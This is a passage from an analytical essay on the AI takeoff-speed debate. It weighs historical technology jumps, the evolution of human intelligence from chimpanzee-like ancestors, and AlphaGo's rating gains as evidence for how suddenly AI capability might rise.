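Two examples cannot show how common such jumps are, so AI Impacts looked for historical data on technologies that might have jumped. It found these technologies through its own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. It examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of them contained a jump of more than ten years' progress, and fifteen contained one of more than a hundred years'. In many of these, the older data are so patchy that the earlier trend is uncertain. Ten events produced jumps of more than a hundred years that the researchers judged to be clearly outside the trend.

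| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once | Early usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | A royal tomb |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | Ran at a loss for years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Failed after about a month |
| Second working cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A lasting service |
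| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Too inaccurate for anything smaller than a city |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Won a prize |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | Became the world's busiest road bridge |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | Cost about as much per ton as other explosives |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load | About 500 | Cut Moscow to New York from 14 hours to 24 minutes |
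| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Working temperature | 140 | Worked at over 90 degrees above absolute zero |

Some of these fit Christiano's view that large jumps happen where few people are trying. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and Grace could find no better reason for it than that its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good. One businessman, Cyrus Field, led all five attempts to lay an Atlantic cable and kept raising money after most people had lost interest. Germany used the Paris Gun, which sent shells 25 miles up, to frighten Parisians. Guns like it had perhaps been possible for some time but not worth the trouble.

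The bomb, the 1919 flight, the missile and the superconductor are harder for him to explain this way, because people were competing hard to improve the technologies these overtook. A material related to the superconductor had surprised physicists in 1986 by working at about 30 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the limit that their theory allowed. The superconductor was found the next year, as researchers rushed to try similar compounds, and it tripled the record. In all four cases, a different kind of device or material overtook the one that most people had been refining.

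A jump of this kind does not require a secret. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so one that can cross the Atlantic has to travel at about 7,000 knots, far faster than any plane of the 1950s. Grace points out that anyone who watched rockets improving faster than planes could have predicted the jump years ahead. Competition did not prevent the jump, because a slower missile would have fallen into the sea before reaching its target.

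### What the count says about the base rate

AI Impacts called the base rate "extremely low" in 2018, when it had confirmed only about five jumps of more than ten years. By April 2020 it had found fifteen events that clearly caused a jump of that size, including the ten in the table, and 48 less clear cases. The phrase "extremely low" was still in the version that AI Impacts last updated in May 2020.

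The two can be partly reconciled. AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so the share that did is much higher than it would be for technologies chosen at random. It describes its results as only a loose upper bound. Many of the trends also cover centuries or millennia. On average, each had about one large, clear jump per thousand years, which would give a roughly 3 percent chance of one in any thirty years.

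But that yearly rate is also misleading for a modern technology, because it averages in long ancient periods when hardly anything changed and few records survive. Large and clear jumps account for 14 percent of all the progress in these trends, and 12 of the 38 trends had at least one. The chance of a jump in a given year can fairly be called "extremely low", but the chance that a technology will jump at some point in its history cannot.

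The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had no interest in jumps. He judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24 percent of the 50 technologies. His sample is fairer, but he judged each technology much more quickly, mostly by reading its Wikipedia article and deciding for himself. He also suspected that his interest in the subject made him see too many jumps.

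Sempere guessed that about a third of his 12 big cases would pass the stricter test AI Impacts uses for a large and clear jump, which would be 4 in 50, or 8 percent. A partial check suggests his guess was roughly right. The two studies had eight technologies in common. Sempere rated seven of them as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts confirmed three of those it examined. Some of the remaining disagreement may be because the two studies used different measures. One critic objected that petroleum use, for example, will rise sharply when petroleum replaces something else, and that the better question is whether people's ability to heat their homes or travel also jumped.

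Sempere raised his estimate for AI to about a 30 percent chance of a large, clear jump at some point. He admitted that he had no principled method for this adjustment. Neither count separates measures that many groups were competing to improve from those that nobody cared about, so neither directly tests the claim that competition makes jumps rarer. Together, the counts suggest that large jumps are uncommon but not exceptional, occurring in perhaps one technology in ten. The four cases above show that they can happen amid heavy competition.

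Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, doubted that such frequencies are much use once we know what kind of technology is involved. Suppose that in 1800 a visitor from space announces that unknown physics will let people build bombs that can flatten a city. Bensinger argued that even a little physics, however uncertain, would help more in guessing how powerful those bombs might be than the entire history of ships and buildings.

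The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that he would start from the frequency anyway. If one technology in 20 had made a comparable leap, he would begin at 5 percent and then raise his estimate a good deal on hearing that the physics was new. He knew of no fact about AI that should change his estimate as much. He expected AGI to be ordinary AI on a larger scale, and he thought most of the disagreement depended on whether this was true. Bensinger expected something more because general intelligence had already appeared once, in humans, who took over the world.

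## From chimpanzees to humans

In his essay, Christiano asked people who expect a fast takeoff which historical examples they find most telling. In their transcript, Yudkowsky lists humans and chimpanzees, fission weapons, AlphaGo and the Wright brothers, then returns to humans and chimpanzees. He gives this case extra weight because it is about intelligence itself. Unlike bombs and planes, which show how technologies can behave, human evolution shows what kinds of mind are possible.

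### A smooth rise in brain size and a late rise in power

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, according to the complete ape genomes that Yoo and colleagues published in 2025. Smithsonian Magazine's *Chimpanzees remember things faster than you do* gives the familiar figure of 98 percent shared DNA, but the 2025 genomes show that this figure covers only the stretches that line up neatly. At least an eighth of the genome does not line up in a simple way between any two ape species, though much of that part is repetitive DNA with no known function.

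The human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres, roughly three and a half times that of a chimpanzee. The human cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer most important for planning and language, has about 16 billion neurons, only about twice as many as a chimpanzee's. In 2016 Christine Collins and colleagues at Vanderbilt University estimated 3.7 billion neurons in one half of a chimpanzee's cortex, which implies about 7.4 billion in the whole.

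A few hundred thousand chimpanzees live in African forests, and some crack nuts with stones. Humans number more than eight billion, live all over the world, and have walked on the Moon. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's technology but less than a tenth of its effect on the world. He points out that they have not built spaceships that get even 10 percent of the way to the Moon.

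How sudden human evolution was depends on the measure. Thomas Püschel and colleagues (2024) analysed fossil skulls from the past seven million years and found that brains grew gradually within each species, rather than in leaps when a new species appeared. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, within the last 0.3 percent of the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Brain size therefore rose fairly smoothly, while power over the world stayed low and then rose sharply, as it might if ability had crossed a threshold. It is hard to find a single advance of the kind that AI Impacts counts as a jump, because the change was spread over about 240,000 generations, each with its own small genetic changes.

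Any estimate of how quickly AI could make a similar leap depends heavily on when the human leap is taken to have begun. Animals have had nervous systems for about 600 million years, and people have done AI research for about 70. If the two ran in proportion, the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split would correspond to roughly eight months of research, and the last 20,000 years to less than a day. But AI research may not follow evolution's proportions, so the precedent gives no usable estimate of how long the same change would take in AI.

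### What natural selection favoured

Christiano accepts that the change was enormous, but replies that natural selection had hardly been favouring the abilities that make humans so powerful. The AI researcher Richard Ngo named this the "changing selection pressures" argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020).

A chimpanzee with slightly more talent for science would not have had more offspring. The skills that help chimpanzees survive overlap only slightly with those needed for science or technology, though this overlap is why selection eventually produced humans. Easy improvements in scientific and technological skills could therefore go unused for millions of years, and a few simple changes could then bring a large gain. Selection can also quickly begin to favour a skill it didn't favour before, because the value of a skill changes as an animal and its surroundings change.

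Christiano adds that natural selection doesn't favor traits because they will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who benefit much less from human intelligence than groups do. Someone who passes on knowledge to the next generation may gain almost nothing by it.

On this account, humans leapt ahead on a measure that nothing was pushing up, and the argument from competition does not apply to such measures. New technologies also often start high on features that nobody cares about. AI Impacts gives the example of the first plane, which was 40 feet wide and was not preceded by albatross-sized ones. Developers do try to make AI useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise much more steadily in AI than it did in evolution.

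AI Impacts makes the same reply and doubts that early humans were so exceptional at what selection did favour, which was prospering physically and socially in the short term. Geneticists infer from variation in modern DNA that our ancestors' breeding population was on the order of ten thousand for much of the last million years, which gives this doubt some support. Judged by reproductive success, they were an unremarkable large mammal until recently.

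Christiano also put a limit on how strongly the human case can support a jump in AI. Suppose intelligence is an ordinary technology that improves smoothly when people work on it directly, and let *q* be the probability that selection would still produce a leap like the human one, in the way he describes. Seeing the leap can then multiply the odds of a jump in AI by at most 1/*q*. Someone who started at 20 percent could rise to at most 33 percent if *q* is one half, or 71 percent if *q* is one tenth. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky gave a figure for *q*, but Yudkowsky thinks theories that explain away the few contrary cases are often not very probable, which amounts to saying that *q* is low.

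### A small change that opens many domains

*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* records Yudkowsky's first reaction to the argument, which was that he could not see why it was a rejoinder. Human ancestors became much better at science in a short time, whether or not they were being selected for it.

He developed this argument in 2021. Building the first nuclear power plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and the control of heat. No animal's ancestors practised any of these, so natural selection could not have trained a creature in each one separately. It selected human ancestors for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting one another, and the resulting brain was general enough for nuclear engineering. People also had to invent things such as writing and science, but these needed no new brain design and so could spread very fast by evolutionary standards.

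Natural selection cannot spread many genetic changes at once. Yudkowsky concludes that some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like design must give rise to abilities in a great many domains together.

This argument shows that such designs exist. Humans are an example, whatever traits natural selection favoured as they evolved. The fact that the design evolved without anyone looking for it even suggests that people who are looking could find it too.

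The argument that the step was small is less convincing. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 35 million single letters, and roughly half of those changes happened on the human side. Most had no effect, but the rest could still include thousands of useful ones. Even if the step was small compared with the whole design of a brain, it may have combined a hundred separate improvements, each of which a developer would have to discover. Yudkowsky's point about the limits of natural selection also makes a single sudden rewiring of the brain less likely.

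The evolutionary comparison also leaves open when AI developers would achieve generality. Evolution produced animals with excellent eyesight, balance and social sense before it added whatever made humans general. Christiano argues that if generality is very useful, developers will accept higher costs or slower systems to get it as early as possible, so the first systems to have it would be weaker than humans. AI Impacts similarly concludes that selection for human-like success could have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable.

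*Homo floresiensis*, a human species about a metre tall that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until around 50,000 years ago, had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's. It seems to have made sharp stone flakes, which wild chimpanzees do not do deliberately. However, its ancestors probably had larger brains, so it does not show that human-like abilities could have evolved without a larger brain evolving first.

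Yudkowsky finds it "very plausibly true" that the first general AI systems will be less sophisticated than human brains, and even expects their designs to be simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. He denies that this would provide much extra time. Once a system has the right design, its developers could make it a hundred times larger by adding hardware, whereas evolution could not enlarge skulls that much. The system might also start with skills that early humans lacked, such as writing code, exact arithmetic or mastering Go in a day.

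Those skills support both sides of the argument, because a system with them is worth selling before it is general. Yudkowsky allowed for this. He thought gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections, leads somewhat more towards partial generality than evolution did, because it learns shallow patterns from huge amounts of data and so covers many domains without the depth of even a chimpanzee. He also granted that partly general systems "other than humans" might come first and stay around for a few years, and that those years had already begun if GPT-3 counted as one.

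Ngo gives another reason for the order to differ. An animal has to do everything for itself, so one that excelled at mathematics but couldn't find food would die. People can fill the gaps in an AI system's abilities, so an incomplete system can still be useful. Developers therefore have a reason to build and improve intermediate designs that natural selection would have eliminated.

### More brain or better algorithms

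In a conversation with Christiano and Yudkowsky on 21 September 2021, Cotra asked Yudkowsky how much of his view depended on how the human brain came to differ from the chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky thought that better neural algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information, had made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Cotra asked whether he would expect something different from AI if he came to believe that brain size explained most of the change. He said that would be a pretty different world, and that intelligence would be less dangerous by default if human ancestors had simply added more of the same brain tissue and got predictably more in return.

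Christiano guessed that the difference was mainly size or number of neurons. Yudkowsky found this view so odd that he had refused to believe Christiano held it until Christiano said so. They then argued about elephants, dinosaurs and birds.

| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | About 1.4 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | About 0.4 kg | About 28 billion | About 7 billion |
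| African elephant | About 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | About 0.02 kg | 3 billion | 2 billion, in the equivalent region |

Yudkowsky pointed out that elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours. If more synapses (the connections between neurons) were enough for greater intelligence, elephants could have added them with a much smaller share of their energy than human ancestors needed, and without the danger that large heads pose in human childbirth. Christiano answered that elephants mostly need big brains to run big bodies, but conceded that his view takes "a modest predictive hit" because large animals aren't much smarter.

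The counts in the table support him. Nearly all of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, and its cortex has only about a third as many as ours. But Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that a long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human number. Unless that estimate is far too high, having many cortical neurons is not enough to give an animal general capability.

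Yudkowsky argued that each addition to the brain would have been a smaller relative burden for a large dinosaur than for an early human, so if intelligence had always brought steady returns, dinosaurs should have become intelligent first. He inferred that human ancestors had acquired better algorithms in the meantime. Cotra questioned how much intelligence would have helped a dinosaur, given how it lived. Christiano thought that elephants might well become smart within tens of millions of years, or perhaps 100 million, and dinosaurs within hundreds of millions. In his view, the fastest lineage became intelligent first, with primates beating birds "by a hair".

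Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found in 2016 that parrots and songbirds have about twice as many neurons as monkeys with brains of the same weight. Compact brains that need few resources are therefore biologically possible, yet primates never evolved them. Christiano used this against the dinosaur and elephant arguments, which both assume that evolution would have made an improvement if the animal could have supported it. Yudkowsky replied that because birds are tiny, selection favors efficiency in them more than size.

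Christiano also argued that something unusual was happening well before the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Brain size had been rising at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds, and chimpanzees are about as clever as non-human animals get. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if the things that made chimpanzees and humans exceptional were unrelated. Yudkowsky thought the acceleration was to be expected if clever animals had better algorithms.

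Cotra then pointed out that Yudkowsky had given reasons to believe that algorithms improved somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but none to believe in a major improvement between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not require the later improvement in the same way. He thought 95 percent of the relevant improvements should already have been present in the last common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans. He still expected many genetic changes to brain circuits after that, though with less confidence.

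With this concession, the two men disagree less than they seemed to. Christiano would accept one difference between humans and their smaller-brained ancestors as large as that between two generations of AI architecture, provided there were about ten similar ones further back. Yudkowsky proposed 27 recent differences and 243 earlier ones. Christiano thought 27 of that size implausible, but both ratios put only about a tenth of the important inventions on the human side of the split. The rapid rise in human capability would then depend on improvements that had accumulated over a very long time with little visible effect.

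### Four standard deviations

Christiano had expected chimpanzees to be far less intelligent than a human with a brain of that size would be. His estimate suggested otherwise, so he took more seriously the view that the difference between chimpanzees and humans is mostly brain size. He extended the relationship between brain size and intelligence among humans down to a chimpanzee's brain and allowed for modest adaptations to culture. This gave a result about four standard deviations below the human average, or an IQ of 40, which he thought roughly matched the real gap.

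A rough calculation using numbers other than Christiano's gives a similar result. Human brain volumes have a standard deviation of about 10 percent, and a human brain is about 3.5 times the size of a chimpanzee's, which is equivalent to about 13 successive increases of 10 percent. Correlations between brain volume and test scores are mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. Multiplying 13 by these correlations gives a difference in test scores of about 2.5 to 5 standard deviations. This extrapolates a weak correlation far beyond the range of healthy human brains, and some of the correlation may come from things that affect both size and scores, such as childhood health.

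Yudkowsky objected to the comparison itself. People with an IQ of 40 often have brain damage or a disorder of brain development, so they are not simply scaled-down versions of other people. A human with enough brain damage to be in a coma does worse than any healthy monkey. Christiano replied that a coma is more than four standard deviations down, and that he probably had more respect for chimpanzees than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky said that he respected them too, but that what humans do is "not just scaled-up chimpstuff". No test scores chimpanzees and people on the same scale across the whole range of intellectual work, so nobody can say whether the gap is really four standard deviations or far more.

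Genetics offers some evidence for each side. A gene called ARHGAP11B arose on the human line after it split from the chimpanzee line. When Michael Heide and colleagues introduced it into marmoset fetuses in 2020, the monkeys' cortex grew larger and more folded. Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2021 that mice with another human gene, SRGAP2C, had more connections between different parts of the cortex and were better at learning to tell objects apart by touch. Small genetic changes can evidently increase the number of neurons and alter how they connect.

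Yudkowsky had said that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, grew twice as fast as the rest of the brain. In later measurements, Chad Donahue and colleagues (2018) found that its share of the cortex is about 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, and Mariana Gabi and colleagues (2016) found no increase in its share of neurons. These findings favour Christiano, who in any case defined "size" loosely enough to include changes in wiring that usually accompany growth and resemble earlier changes among primates.

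Christiano's view of the brain is only partly reassuring about AI. If tripling the size of a chimpanzee's brain was most of what it took to produce a human, then size alone can make a mind enormously more capable, and developers can triple the computing behind a system in a year or so. The safeguard against a sudden jump is that competing developers already buy as much hardware as they can afford, which had no equivalent in evolution.

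### Whether chimpanzees could have had culture

No human could build a nuclear plant alone, yet both sides of the argument about brains compare individuals. AI Impacts suggests that humans may owe their success to groups that share innovations through language, rather than to vastly better individual minds. Scientific American reports an experiment in which researchers gave the same puzzles to two-year-old children and to adult chimpanzees and orangutans. All did about equally well on physical tasks, but the children were more than twice as competent on social ones. The children copied the experimenter to get food out of a tube, while the apes bit and pummelled the tube.

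The result is hard to explain if a bigger brain simply makes an animal better at everything, because a two-year-old child's brain is already more than twice as big as an adult ape's. However, it compares human minds that are still developing with mature ape minds. Adult humans are far better than apes at physical problems too, though they have had years of instruction.

Ngo uses culture to test Christiano's reply. He grants that chimpanzees have fairly good memory and social understanding, but thinks they seriously lack language, imitation and teaching. He gives a 50 percent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. If they would, evolution overlooked something that a more direct search could have found early, as Christiano believes. If they would not, culture may be out of reach, or nearly useless, until a mind is almost human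 in other ways. A search for useful minds might then produce the same sudden rise in capability that evolution did.

Ngo considers three explanations for the absence of advanced culture in other animals:

- It would be of little use to a species without nearly human general and social skills (40 percent).
- It would be useful, but selection does not favour it directly (45 percent).
- It is too complex to evolve before those other skills exist (15 percent).

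If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, a chain of learners lasts for 1/(1 − *p*) steps on average. That is 10 steps at 90 percent accuracy, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. Steady improvements in memory or attention could therefore make culture rapidly more valuable, even without a new brain mechanism. Ngo cites experiments by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland in support, and thinks the same might happen with AI.

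Christiano's argument depends on the second explanation, and Ngo sees why it could be true. Speech is useless without a listener, a speaker can lie, and a listener may never reciprocate. But chimpanzees and other animals are altruistic in other ways despite similar obstacles, perhaps because altruism starts among relatives and spreads. Ngo still rates the second explanation highest, since he can imagine people breeding chimpanzees for culture and succeeding within a few thousand years.

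He is more doubtful that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their systems, and gives this only a 30 percent chance. He suspects that, before anyone had seen culture, we would not have predicted that it would be so good for chimpanzees. Developers might also train systems on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that wider abilities follow, as happened with GPT-3. General capability would then be a by-product of training, much as it was in evolution.

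Multiplying Ngo's two figures would give Christiano's reply a 15 percent chance, but that is too low, because the second question sets a stricter condition than the reply needs. Developers have to notice when a system has become more useful and build on it, which selection did not do for culture, but they do not have to find every simple improvement promptly. An idea that everyone misses for years could still cause a jump. Ngo himself moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

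### Passing on what one generation learns

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, thinks the cultural explanation removes the precedent altogether. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) writes that in most species, everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genes pass to the next generation. Humans found a way to pass on part of what they learn, so their knowledge began to accumulate at the speed of learning instead of the speed of evolution.

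He estimates the difference with conservative numbers. A brain that makes two small adjustments a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. If only a ten-thousandth of that learning survives in the culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. Individual brains could have improved quite smoothly throughout. The sudden change came when a vast amount of previously lost learning started to accumulate.

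Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste. Developers put most of their computing into one large model, rather than running billions of steps of learning in millions of small systems, deleting them all and keeping one slight change to the design. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing, and Pope doubts that all its preparatory work used as much as the final run. Each new model starts from scratch, but it uses so much more computing than the last that reusing the old learning would not speed up progress nearly as sharply as culture did.

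Pope's description of other animals is too stark. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts and fish for termites by watching their elders. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues showed that chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary could learn from trained companions a skill that none of them had discovered in three months of trying. If animals could already pass on what they learned, it is odd that such a large gain went unused for so long. But other animals mostly fail to improve on what they copy from generation to generation, and Pope's argument can still hold if it rests on that difference.

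The change in humans may then have come from crossing another threshold. If each person who knows a practice teaches it to fewer than one other person on average, it dies out. If the average is slightly above one, the practice can spread and last long enough for others to improve it. A slight gain in memory, trust or group size could raise the average above one. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) found that stone tools stayed relatively simple for more than two million years and became much more complex about 600,000 years ago, when brains were already approaching their modern size. Their dates fit a late threshold better than a simple relationship between brain size and technology.

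AI may also waste more learning than Pope allows. A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed after training, so what a user teaches it in one conversation is missing from the next unless the product saves a note or the developer uses the exchange for later training. This resembles the loss he describes in animals, and capability could rise a lot if every copy of a model could easily keep what the others learn. But the loss is only partial, because models start with humanity's written culture, which chimpanzees never had.

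Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff. AI systems might speed up AI research or gather new data to teach themselves, though he expects either to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture. His argument implies that the human case is weak evidence about how suddenly a trained model will become general, but AI could still have a bottleneck of its own.

### What an observer would have predicted

Yudkowsky suspects that the gradual view would have failed if anyone had applied it to human ancestors. Five million years ago, or one million, gradualists would have dismissed the idea that brains could overtake evolution. Even 20,000 years ago, he says, they would have pointed out that people could eat only what their surroundings offered and that handaxes were nothing compared with a liver or a wasp's sting. Anyone who predicted Moon landings would have met heavy resistance.

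Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about what an observer of human evolution could have foreseen. Christiano thought brains were already changing extraordinarily fast millions of years ago, and culture hundreds of thousands of years ago. He thought it was basically obvious by 20,000 years ago that something far bigger was only tens of thousands of years away. Yudkowsky was not sure he could have predicted this without knowing the outcome.

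Christiano is probably right that there were early signs of what was coming, but an observer would have had to follow brain size or the complexity of tools to see them. Population and territory showed little until near the end. Someone following AI also has to choose which trends to follow.

Evolution also produced many slightly worse versions of humans. Yudkowsky remarks that before a human, evolution can produce a *Homo erectus*, "which is a slightly worse human". That species had a brain roughly two-thirds the size of ours, lasted for well over a million years, and changed the world very little. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and were still living in Europe 45,000 years ago. They disappeared within the next few thousand years, though many people today carry a small amount of their DNA.

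## AlphaGo and AlphaZero

The next case on Yudkowsky's list comes from AI. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the strongest Go players in the world, years before most experts had expected. Progress in Go is easier to measure than progress in bombs or brains, because programs can play one another and the results show how much stronger one is than another.

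### Four programs in two years

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board. A player has about 250 legal moves at a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so a program cannot look far ahead by trying every sequence of moves. The best programs before AlphaGo reached the level of strong amateurs using Monte Carlo tree search, which plays thousands of fast, partly random games from the current position and favours the moves that win most often.

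Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, added two neural networks to this method. The policy network learned to pick out promising moves from about 30 million positions in human games. The value network learned from the program's games against itself to estimate who was winning without playing to the end. This version, later called AlphaGo Fan, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. A smaller version on a single machine won 494 of its 495 games against other programs.

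AlphaGo Lee, which had larger networks than its predecessor, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. Later that year, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and learned only by playing itself. It used one network to both suggest moves and evaluate positions, and it no longer played out random games to help evaluate them. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and beat it 100–0 after three days. AlphaGo Master had the same design as AlphaGo Zero but began by learning from human games. In December 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi.

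DeepMind rated its programs on the Elo scale, which is also standard in chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. A player 200 points ahead should win about 75 percent of games. A lead of 230 points, which DeepMind treats as roughly one amateur rank, raises that to about 79 percent. The table's last column converts each program's lead over Crazy Stone, the best earlier program in DeepMind's tests, into years of progress at the earlier rate, which Christiano puts at 200 points a year.

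| Program | Date | Main chips used in play | Elo rating | Years of earlier progress above Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 edition | 32 ordinary processors | 1,929 | 0 |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 176 graphics chips | 3,144 | 6 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 of Google's AI chips | 3,739 | 9 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 of Google's AI chips | 4,858 | 15 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 of Google's AI chips | 5,185 | 16 |

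### Christiano's estimate

In a conversation on 21 September 2021 (transcript in Christiano and colleagues), Christiano worked out how far ahead of trend this was. He called the final system AlphaZero but used AlphaGo Zero's rating.

He put the final system about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took about five, so DeepMind was 11 years ahead. He then subtracted at least two years for the extra computing power the program used while playing, and a little more because ratings based on games against related programs tend to be too high. That left 7 to 9 years. He later said his overall best guess was probably 10 years, but did not explain the increase.

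Christiano had estimated five years two and a half hours earlier. He counted in "stones", his name for a gap of 230 points, and assumed that programs had improved by one stone a year. At that rate, the same 3,200 points come to about 14 years of progress instead of 16, or 9 years ahead. He attributed three stones to computing power, which left about six years, and lowered this to five because he thought the ratings were inflated. The later estimate is higher mainly because it assumes slower progress before AlphaGo and subtracts less for hardware. Christiano also said he had understated how much of the gap DeepMind had closed by the time it beat Lee Sedol.

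DeepMind's papers support the 3,200-point gain, since AlphaGo Zero's rating is 3,256 points above Crazy Stone's. But DeepMind tested the 2015 edition of Crazy Stone, not a program from 2012, so the gain took about two years instead of five. That puts AlphaGo Zero 14 years ahead of trend before any subtractions. Christiano's subtractions would reduce that to between 10 and 12 years, so his best guess of 10 looks about right or slightly low.

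The allowance for hardware is harder to check. When Silver and colleagues moved the 2015 program from one machine with 8 graphics chips to a network with 176, its rating rose by only 250 points, slightly more than a year's progress. AlphaGo Zero needed much less hardware to play, though its four chips were far better suited to neural networks than Crazy Stone's processors. Its network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead, rated 3,055. That is more than five years' progress ahead of Crazy Stone, and none of that lead comes from extra searching during play.

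Ratings this far above human level are also uncertain. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation because the ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high, but AlphaGo Zero's rating depends on games against other versions of AlphaGo. Its 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee does little to establish the size of its lead. The published ratings put that lead at 1,446 points, but a lead of 1,000 would produce the same score about three times in four. Yudkowsky wondered whether Elo still measures quite the same thing among a few superhuman programs, and Christiano agreed that it is "extremely problematic" there.

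### Whether hindsight made it look predictable

Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker Go player gets at the start to even out the game, as a measure of skill. He suspected that professionals differ much less in stones than in their chances of winning. He also worried that somebody had searched through past data for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. He said that people with enough freedom to choose can always find a trend line that matches what happened.

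Christiano answered that his figures in stones were converted from Elo points, and that the graph of earlier progress was older than AlphaGo. Grace had published it in 2013 in a report for Yudkowsky's institute. The conversion, at 230 points a stone, is loose. In DeepMind's tests, a four-stone handicap raised Crazy Stone's rating by about 600 points, not the 920 that this rate implies. Elo is the safer measure, but using it consistently doubled Christiano's estimate, which counted against him.

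The claim that people could have seen AlphaGo coming is more vulnerable to hindsight. Anyone who extended the old trend from 2015 would have expected a program as strong as Fan Hui in about 2020 and one as strong as AlphaGo Lee in about 2024. Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave AlphaGo a 20 percent chance of beating Lee Sedol. He had not disagreed, though he grew nervous as the match approached and suggested that a friend buy their way out of a bet on it. He did not remember anyone in AI announcing a year earlier that they were trying to beat the professionals.

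He was also struck by how quickly AlphaGo passed through the top human levels. It beat Lee Sedol five months after beating Fan Hui, who held the second-lowest of nine professional ranks. In chess, a computer first beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, and Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, nine years later.

In a comment on the first transcript, Christiano called AlphaGo "very unsurprising". Yudkowsky asked whether he had predicted it at the time, and Christiano offered to search his old comments. He thought a forecaster would have needed to know how progress in Go depended on spending and that DeepMind was about to spend so much. He thought most reasonable assumptions about the effect of spending would have given roughly the right answer.

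### Little investment or a better idea

Christiano attributed the jump to how few people had been working on Go. One programmer had written most of Zen, another leading program. To "pull an AlphaGo", as he put it, is to replace an individual programmer with a large laboratory, which can quickly make improvements that nobody could afford before. He said this cannot happen in an industry that has already spent trillions on research. He saw only "a long slog" in translation, image recognition and self-driving cars, where many more people were working.

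The difference in resources was large. DeepMind's first AlphaGo paper has 20 authors. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its three-day run, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, one machine would have needed more than 12 years to play them all.

Yudkowsky replied that Go also belonged to a rich field, because companies were spending billions on better software (in Yudkowsky and Christiano). But no other team of about 15 people with access to Google's chips was trying to build a system like AlphaGo. He expects the same to be true of the first dangerous AI. He thought AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology, yet it still broke the trend. He put AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, in the same class.

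Christiano rejected the comparison. Hardly any of the money spent on software went to Go, he argued, so total software spending was never a reason to think that Go programs would be hard to improve. For powerful AI to arrive in the same way, people would have to neglect the ability to overpower their rivals as they had neglected Go. He said that this is a claim about what people want, whereas Yudkowsky usually claims that they will look in slightly the wrong place while somebody has a cleverer idea.

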